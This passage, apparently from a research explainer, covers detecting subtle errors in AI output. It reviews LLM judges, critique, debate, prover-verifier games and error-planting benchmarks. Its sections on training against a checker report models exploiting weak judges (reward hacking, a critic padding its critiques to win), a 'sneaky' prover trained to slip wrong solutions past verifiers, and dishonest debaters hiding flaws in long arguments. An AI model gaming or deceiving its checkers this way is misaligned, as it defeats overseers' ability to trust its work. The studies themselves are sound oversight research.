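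The platform's software also affects what people see. X ranks each post by a weighted sum of the predicted chances that a user will like it, repost it or reply to it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt this system from published code and ran simulations based on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sources, compared with 46% for high-credibility ones. Because the score is a sum, likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. In the simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts, but requiring a minimum level of predicted replies and quotes did reduce it. An AI pipeline could have a similar problem if it wrote many drafts and kept those that attracted the most clicks.

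Adding a check to a sharing network may help if it works quickly enough. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated that showing correction notes written by users on X reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But the notes may appear too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an analysis by the same researchers that found the notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation.

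### Exposure and persuasion

An error that spreads widely doesn't necessarily do much harm. In a study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) defined a story's impact as a combination of how many people saw it and how much it changed their intention to get vaccinated.

According to CIDRAP, a research centre that reports on infectious diseases, researchers surveyed thousands of people to measure how 130 headlines affected their intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that US Facebook users could have seen in the first three months of 2021. Fact-checkers had flagged some of these links as misinformation. They hadn't flagged others that suggested vaccines were harmful, often because those links were accurate but misleading.

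The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. The unflagged sceptical stories received hundreds of millions. More than 50 million people saw one Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user, and unflagged ones by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

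This is only an analogy for near-miss errors, because a true story that misleads readers isn't a false claim. But such a story gets past fact-checkers in a similar way, since they look for false statements. The estimates also measure intentions, not actual vaccinations, and the flags may have reduced the number of people who saw the flagged links. If so, part of the difference is due to the check working.

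VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of how much a story put people off vaccination was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. The harm a claim does therefore depends on what it leads people to do, which can't be judged from how false the claim is.

### Frequency, survival and damage

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for errors in a pipeline:

expected harm = frequency × survival × damage per error

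Frequency is how many errors of a given kind enter the pipeline, and damage is the average cost of each one that survives.

Suppose one pipeline writes 10,000 leaflets about a drug whose correct dose is 10 mg, and another writes 10,000 guides to a museum founded in 1893. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Error | Number entering | Survival | Damage per surviving error | Expected harm |
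|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mg instead of 10 mg | 4 | 50% | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| 100 mg instead of 10 mg | 4 | 5% | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| 1894 instead of 1893 | 40 | 50% | £10 | £200 |
| 1393 instead of 1893 | 40 | 5% | £1 | £2 |

The slightly wrong dose and the slightly wrong date survive equally often. The wrong date is ten times as common, but the wrong dose is expected to cause 50 times as much harm because each case is much worse.

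A larger error can do more damage or less. Here a tenfold overdose is ten times as damaging as a slight one, which exactly cancels out its lower survival. A date that is 500 years out does less damage than one that is a year out, because most visitors will realise that it's a misprint. If near-misses and gross errors are equally common, near-misses do more total harm only when

survival of near-misses / survival of gross errors > damage per gross error / damage per near-miss

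So if near-misses survive ten times as often, they do more harm unless each gross error is at least ten times as damaging.

The damage also depends on how people use the claim. A dose of 12 mg might be harmless if the drug has a wide safety margin, while a founding date that is one year out could be expensive if it decides who gets a grant, as in the earlier bridge example. Later safeguards, such as a pharmacist who would question a dose of 100 mg, reduce the damage from an error but don't affect its survival, which refers only to what happens within the pipeline.

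Two errors with the same expected harm can carry different risks. In the table, the slight overdose causes a £5,000 loss in one of every 5,000 leaflets on average, while the tenfold overdose causes a £50,000 loss in about one of every 50,000. A hospital may reasonably care more about preventing the larger loss.

### Do models know which errors are serious?

An AI judge could save people time by reporting only the serious errors, but it may not agree with people about which errors are serious. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one character in each of a set of Chinese image captions to make the gender, age, garment or colour wrong. They asked 25 students and four models to rate the captions from 0 to 100. In one version of the test, the correct caption appeared next to the faulty one, so the main task was to judge how serious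 the error was. The average scores below are calculated from the paper's statistical estimates for that version. Lower scores mean worse errors.

| Error | People | Doubao | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | 26 | 44 | 70 |
| Wrong colour | 38 | 62 | 79 |
| Wrong age | 51 | 66 | 78 |
| Wrong garment | 59 | 70 | 87 |

Every error involved a single character, but people rated some as far more serious than others. GPT-4o rated every error as less serious than people did, and rated a wrong colour as no worse than a wrong age. Two DeepSeek models ranked the errors in the same order as GPT-4o. Only Doubao, made by ByteDance, ranked them as people did, but most of the differences between its scores weren't statistically significant.

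People's rankings also vary between experiments. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people rated colour errors as the worst. These ratings measure how bad a caption seems, not the damage it would do. Calling a yellow shirt purple does little harm in a holiday album, but it could do a lot in a police appeal for witnesses.

### Equal error rates, different severity

Two models can make equally many errors but differ in how serious those errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 10,000 questions. AI judges scored each answer from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication, and human raters scored a sample to check the judges. Wang summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

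log₁₀ N = a − bm

Here N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a sets the overall number of errors, and b sets how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each extra point of severity divides N by 10ᵇ.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but Wang estimated b at 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Errors would therefore become about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek, and about 13 times rarer for Ministral.

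These two slopes may not be comparable because, in the version based on AI judges' scores, Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope to all of its errors but Ministral's only to errors that scored at least 2.5. Wang's simpler test, which counted the errors that scored 3 or more, is more convincing. It showed significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar overall error rates.

Human raters also sorted a sample of errors by cause. Of the mildest errors, 71% were failures to retrieve a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Of the most serious, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. This difference is partly true by definition, because Wang's scale reserves the highest scores for fabrications.

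The scale also rates the answer, not its consequences. A dose of 12 mg instead of 10 mg might get a low score because it preserves the gist of the answer, even if it could injure a patient. Anyone using such scores in the harm formula would first have to work out how much harm each kind of error does in practice.

Counts of mild errors don't reliably predict serious ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many serious errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.44, and were much too low for 17 of the 21 models. Wang didn't test proprietary models or reasoning models, so the best current systems may behave differently. But a pipeline that makes only small mistakes on easy test cases could still make serious ones on harder work.

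## Can critics and debate show a judge the small errors?

A council officer who signs off a document about the bridge may have much less information about the bridge's history than the model that wrote the document. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. Many of these methods rely on the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it alone, and that a judge can therefore catch more errors if another AI points them out.

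For example, suppose a model argues that the bridge, which opened in 1937, qualifies for the repair grant mentioned earlier:

1. The grant covers bridges that opened between 1900 and 1936.
2. The council made its final payment to the builders in November 1936.
3. The council made final payments only after a bridge had opened.
4. The bridge therefore opened by November 1936 and qualifies.

Step 3 is false. The council usually worked that way, but its contract for this bridge required full payment in advance. An officer working alone would have to doubt a step that sounds routine, then search the archive for the contract. If someone points to the payment clause, the officer only has to read it.

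Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found some evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Their models solved 60% to 74% of a set of code and logic tasks, but correctly judged 76% to 91% of answers to them. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a model that accepted every answer would have been right about 60% to 74% of the time.

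### Pointing out the flaw

The simplest method is critique, in which a model lists the flaws in an argument and the judge decides whether they are real. A good critic of the grant argument would quote step 3 and cite the payment clause. But the critic may find step 3 as plausible as the judge does. It may also raise a false objection, for example that the grant excludes road bridges, and the judge may believe it.

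*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* tested critique on errors meant to be subtle. OpenAI asked contractors to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT and confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The AI critics caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

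The critics' advantage over people may be greater for subtle bugs. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs but 63% for natural bugs, which were usually easier for people to spot. These figures measure raters' preferences, not how many bugs the critiques caught. OpenAI had also trained its critic mostly on planted bugs, which could explain the difference.

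The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more invented and trivial ones. When contractors edited the critic's output, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

### Adding a second side

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. If the attacker cites the payment clause, the defender might reply that it covered only the steel. The attacker could then quote the sentence that says it covered the whole bridge. Each exchange narrows the dispute, ideally until the judge can settle it by reading one line. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where an argument about a large piece of software comes down to which version of a library is installed. Debate can fail if the judge finds the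 defender's false reply more convincing than the attacker's true one, or doesn't check either.

Elasky and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the critic could agree with the answer if it thought it was right. They compared this with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed. The code tasks came from programming competitions, and the logic tasks were ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

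The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
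| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The three judges' miss rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while their false alarm rates stayed about the same, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more likely to call any answer wrong.

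In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. In the grant example, such a judge might note that the critic disputes step 3 but never open the contract. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other.

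When debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so an error that the critic misses is likely to get past the judge too. Most of the critics' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same model family, which may make them more likely to share mistakes.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, 94% to 99% of verdicts in the three successful pairs stayed the same.

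The errors in this experiment were the models' own, and they could be small or large. A wrong grid might differ from the right one in one square or in all of them, and a wrong program might fail one test or every test. The reported gains cover errors of all sizes, so they don't show whether debate helped more with near-misses.

### Debate and human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong one about half the time.

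People judged 70.1% of claims correctly after a debate and 60.0% after hearing the single adviser. Before hearing either, they were right 61% to 63% of the time. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views. The 4.7-point advantage for the sceptics wasn't statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

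The errors in this study were probably near-misses in that they fitted their context, because the researchers selected claims whose false versions would be plausible. But the study included no absurd claims for comparison, so it can't show whether the benefit depends on plausibility.

The single adviser was also easy to beat because the researchers so often made it argue for the wrong side. A real assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right more often than the adviser was. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, write that they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose its own answer.

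Recchia and colleagues also question an earlier success, a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could chat with a model answered exam questions better than people or the model alone. They reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Participants did best when they sent none. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

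Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern isn't conclusive. For a second set of questions, about long stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and whether the answer was right. But if the explanation is right, people could have beaten the model without ever finding a mistake in its reasoning. That strategy wouldn't help with step 3 unless the officer already knew about the contract.

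They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a short AI-written argument for each option. Those who didn't see the arguments got 69% right, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who saw them got 73% right, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. It involved 106 freelancers and 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

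People with the research questions got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by accepting all of them. The research questions may not have been good enough to help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less when it was. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

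If so, near-misses would be harder to catch than gross errors because more of their details are true. An officer who researched the grant argument could confirm the grant's dates and the payment in November 1936, and become more confident in the conclusion without testing step 3. But Recchia and colleagues didn't compare small errors with large ones, so this is a guess.

### Training against a checker

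A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards in training a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

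The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected an answer. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With an even weaker judge, a further round of debate helped. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which didn't involve training.

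The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials the judge favoured long answers, so the critic's critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that this left less room for detail. That could matter most for subtle errors. A critic can cite a payment clause in 150 words, but it may need more to explain why a step that is usually true fails in this case.

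Prover-verifier games train the checker as well as the writer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, describe a version for school maths problems with known answers. Each round has two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepts.

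In the grant example, the sneaky prover might write the four-step argument above. The verifier could learn not to accept a payment date as evidence of an opening date, and the helpful prover could learn to cite the opening itself. The training would fail if the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes. It also requires someone to know the right answers.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. Early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. GPT-4's average soundness rating for the parts of the wrong solutions rose, but the worst part still scored very low. People working under a time limit also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although this result comes from a pilot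 study with design flaws.

This is good evidence that pressure from a checker can remove gross errors first and leave near-misses. However, the sneaky prover is only a training tool, and nobody would use it to write real documents. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which is the purpose of the method. The drawback was that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

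The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

A critic can check all four steps of the grant argument, but not every step of an argument with thousands. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions, in which a dishonest debater could often make a long argument for a wrong answer. Both sides knew the answer was wrong, but neither could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

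The dishonest debater can defend a wrong answer without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Some of these claims will eventually be false because the answer is wrong, but the debater may not know which.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime by choosing some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, which is extremely hard.

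They don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side might persuade a judge that its own proof is much easier to check. The physics arguments worried them more, because those looked like honest arguments. In both kinds of argument, almost any step a judge picked would be correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. The false step may be a near-miss, but it is hard to find mainly because the argument is long, not because the step is close to the truth.

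One solution is to make the model write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to check, but the checking takes up much of the time that debate was meant to save. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate instead. The prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover can't reliably show that any estimate is wrong, so it can't expect to win.

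The drawback is that the prover may also lose with a correct argument. If an argument needs all 20 of its steps to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. The method therefore works only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities change slightly. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in their main theorem.

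Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, make this requirement a rule. The critic can either challenge one of the smaller claims or show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in them. If the critic shows that it is too sensitive, the argument loses.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose a model says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so the model must be wrong about at least a sixth of the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as support. A critic who checks one of those at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. But if the model says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

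Li and colleagues use ρ for an argument's sensitivity to errors. A critic who chooses well has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim, so ρ is 4 in the two-thirds example. If each paper's claim depends on further claims, and the debate goes through d levels, the chance of following the error all the way down is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of finding the error. About 190 debates would raise that chance to 95%, while checking everything could involve nearly a million claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions about how people judge claims.

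These protocols reject arguments in which one false step could change the conclusion. They don't make such a step easier to find in a long argument. A chain of 40 inferences about the bridge's finances would have a ρ of 40, because the conclusion depends on every one. A model trying to show that the bridge qualified for the grant would do better to cite several independent records of the opening, so that an error in one wouldn't change the answer.

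Both proofs also assume that the human's verdict on the last small claim is correct. If a debate narrows to the false claim that the council paid its builders only after a bridge had opened, and the judge accepts it because it sounds right, the error still gets through.

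## How should checks be tested and tuned for small errors?

Suppose a council tests an AI judge on 1,000 wrong dates, of which 900 are gross errors like 1637 and 100 are near-misses like 1936. The judge catches 95% of the gross errors and 50% of the near-misses, or 905 in total, which looks like a good score. But if the pipeline makes nine near-misses for every gross error, the same judge will catch only 545 of every 1,000 errors.

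Adding correct dates to the test hides the problem further. If the test also includes 1,000 correct dates and the judge rejects 2% of them, the judge's overall accuracy is 94%.

A better test plants errors of several fixed sizes among correct claims and reports the miss rate for each size alongside the false alarm rate.

### Planting errors of graded size

For the visitors' guide, a tester could move some dates by one year, some by ten and some by a hundred, and leave the rest unchanged. Errors of each size should come in two versions, one that agrees with the surrounding text and one that conflicts with it, because even a large error can be hard to notice when it fits the context. The tester should measure the miss rate for omissions separately. About 100 errors of each kind is a sensible minimum. If a judge misses half the errors, the margin of error on its miss rate is about 10 percentage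 points with 100 errors and 20 with 25.

The tester has to set the size of each error before any model sees it. In *SciReview*, experts plant plausible errors in research texts, but the test sorts these errors into "baseline" and "challenging" tiers by how well leading models do on them. These tiers are useful for comparing new models but, like the near-miss items in *SIN-Bench*, they can't show whether small errors are harder to catch.

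In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested models on citation errors of three sizes. American lawyers usually cite a case together with the page that supports their point. Verma altered real citations in three ways: swapping the case for one from an unrelated document, swapping it for another case cited earlier in the same document, or keeping the case and changing only the page. Fourteen model configurations then read the cited text and decided whether it supported the lawyer's point. The table shows results for four of them on citations from court opinions, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

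| Model | Valid citations rejected | Unrelated case missed | Related case missed | Wrong page missed | d′ for wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 0.8% | 19% | 64% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 0.3% | 12% | 44% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 13% | 0.2% | 10% | 40% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.2% | 8% | 39% | 0.7 |

All four models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only unrelated cases. The false alarm rate matters as much as the miss rate. GPT-4o missed the fewest wrong pages, but only because it rejected a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the most, yet it told right pages from wrong ones about as well as Gemini and GPT-5.4.

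The true miss rates for wrong pages may be a little lower, because some of the pages labelled "wrong" may support the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample of the citations disagreed with the test's labels 12% to 16% of the time. The grades also measure how well the cited text fits the topic, not how far a page number is from the right one.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors, graded by severity, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. On average, almost every system tested caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones.

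A check's perfect catch rate can be meaningless if its false alarm rate is unknown. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 22 flaws that researchers had written into the evidence for a study's conclusions. But it also raised a concern about the unaltered version in 18 of the 22 comparisons.

### Three existing test sets

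*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers to questions in medicine, maths, science, coding and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or marked the specific errors in its reasoning. The researchers intended the dataset partly for experiments on debate and critique, in which a model that does badly on a subject can serve as the weak judge of a stronger model.

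In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted one error in each of 713 machine-learning papers. They had a model list each paper's main claims and then rewrite passages to undermine one of them. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. Its first choice was right only 9% of the time.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used natural errors instead. Its test set, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 published papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. Fifty-nine led to a correction and 32 to a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error.

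| Test set | Source of the errors | Can it measure false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| FindTheFlaws | Flawed answers, with the errors marked by experts | Yes, because it includes correct answers |
| FLAWS | Planted by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, because every paper has a planted error |
| SPOT | Made by the papers' authors | Only roughly, because it counts every other objection as false |

None of the three grades errors by size. FLAWS has the same problem as SciReview, because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that a model called too easy or that a fresh copy of the model that planted it could find. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 planted and 39% of those Gemini planted survived this filter. The surviving errors are serious, since each undermines a main claim, but they are in the test because a model missed them.

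Newer models do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from maths and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computing power on the harder ones, found 89.7%.

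The jump from 21.1% overstates the improvement since o3, because that score covered every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in at least one of four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, and they don't report how many false objections the tool made on these papers. When they offered an earlier version to authors at two conferences, only 56% and 65% of those who answered a survey said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

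*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent equivalent to FLAWS, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system, an open-source reviewer running GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. It caught 83% of false claims and 85% of flaws in experiments, but only 47% of small edits to the maths, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript. This is consistent with small errors being harder to catch, although some of the edits may have been harmless. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and found that seven, mostly changed numbers and altered claims about results, were ambiguous or not errors.

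### Planted and natural errors

A planted error often contradicts the rest of the document because the tester changes only one passage, whereas a natural error may be consistent throughout. If the bridge's historian misread the opening year in the archive, then the introduction, timeline and picture captions will all give 1936, and a judge that checks for contradictions will not detect the error.

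Test results also depend heavily on how the errors were planted. GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors in FLAWS, but Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a GPT-5 checker that found 60% of 90 errors they had planted in their own papers. The checkers worked differently, but Bianchi and colleagues also included simple miscalculations and wrong citations, while Xi and colleagues had removed easy errors from FLAWS. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, made the planted errors subtler after leading models caught nearly all of the first set. GPT-5.5 then caught 71 out of 100.

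Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Gemma missed far more of its own mistakes than planted ones, but OpenAI's planted bugs were usually harder for people to spot than natural bugs. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that errors planted by a language model may be the kind that other language models notice.

Natural errors are a biased sample too. SPOT includes only mistakes that someone noticed and the authors admitted, so it can't include any that were subtle enough for every reader to miss.

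Bianchi and colleagues looked for errors that readers hadn't reported by running their checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One GPT-5 model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second removed false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of them. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They describe most of the mistakes as fairly minor.

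Some of the errors were large but had passed peer review. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. A reviewer who didn't know the dataset may have found 30 million reasonable.

These results also suggest that SPOT's precision scores are too low. Son and colleagues counted objections as false when they didn't match a known error, but if most papers contain several unreported mistakes, some of those objections were probably right.

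The 60% catch rate can be used to estimate how many mistakes the papers really contain, but it was measured on planted errors, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those resemble natural ones. If 83% of the 4.7 mistakes the checker reports per paper are real, and it finds 60% of all mistakes, the total is about 6.5 per paper. Litvak considers a similar correction for each type of error and points out that it fails for any type that no system catches, because there is no count to scale up.

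An organisation can reduce this problem by collecting errors from its own pipeline. Experts would check a random sample of finished guides against the archive, record every mistake and its size, and run the judge on the same guides. This is slow, but a few dozen natural errors would show whether the planted ones are realistic. Planted errors can then provide the many examples needed at each size.

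### The cost of a stricter judge

Once a tester knows a judge's miss rate for near-misses, the obvious response is to tell the judge to be more careful. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) tested this by having two open-weight models review 55 conference papers with 145 planted errors, each of which conflicted with evidence elsewhere in the same paper. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to compare the numbers and claims with the tables and figures.

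With the ordinary request, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables showed the opposite. Reversing a trend is a gross error in meaning, even though it changes only one word. The models did best on invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant and giving a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can spot from the sentence alone. One model caught about 70% of these.

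Alharbi doesn't report how often the models objected to correct passages, so they may have caught more errors partly because they objected more often overall. The models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are also much weaker than current ones.

In Verma's tests on court opinions, a prompt that told models to check whether the cited page itself supported the claim raised the share of wrong pages caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms by 1 to 25 points. Most configurations became slightly better at telling wrong pages from right ones. Their d′, calculated from the published rates, rose in 12 of 14 cases, though never by more than about 0.3. Verma's conclusion that the models became more sceptical without becoming more selective is therefore slightly too pessimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 1.4 to 1.7 with hardly any extra false alarms, while Gemini 2.5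 Flash fell from 1.4 to 1.1 because its false alarm rate tripled.

When most claims are correct, even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate means rejecting many more correct claims. Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 claims and 2% are wrong, with 100 gross errors and 100 near-misses. The judge from the start of this section catches 95% of the gross errors and 50% of the near-misses, and rejects 2% of correct claims. If the formulas for d′ hold, lowering the score needed to flag a claim until the judge rejects 10% of correct claims would raise its catch rates to 99% for gross errors and 78% for near-misses.

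| | Original judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gross errors caught, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Near-misses caught, out of 100 | 50 | 78 |
| Correct claims flagged, out of 9,800 | 196 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 43% | 15% |

The stricter judge catches 32 more errors and raises 784 more false alarms, or about 24 for each extra error. If a person needs five minutes to deal with a flag, catching each extra error takes about two hours. That time is well worth spending to catch a wrong drug dose, but far too long to spend on a museum's founding date.

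The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)a)

where π is the share of claims that are wrong, h is the share of wrong claims the judge catches, and a is the false alarm rate. In a test where half the claims are wrong, 90% of the stricter judge's flags would be real. Testers should therefore recalculate this share using the error rate they expect in practice.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to the number of errors. The stricter judge flags 11.6% of claims when only 2% are wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, discusses a standard correction. If r is the share of claims flagged and m is the miss rate, then

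π = (r − a) / (1 − a − m)

In the example, this gives (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.785, or 2%. But the correction is fragile when errors are rare. If the tester had measured the false alarm rate as 11% instead of 10%, the formula would give 0.7%.

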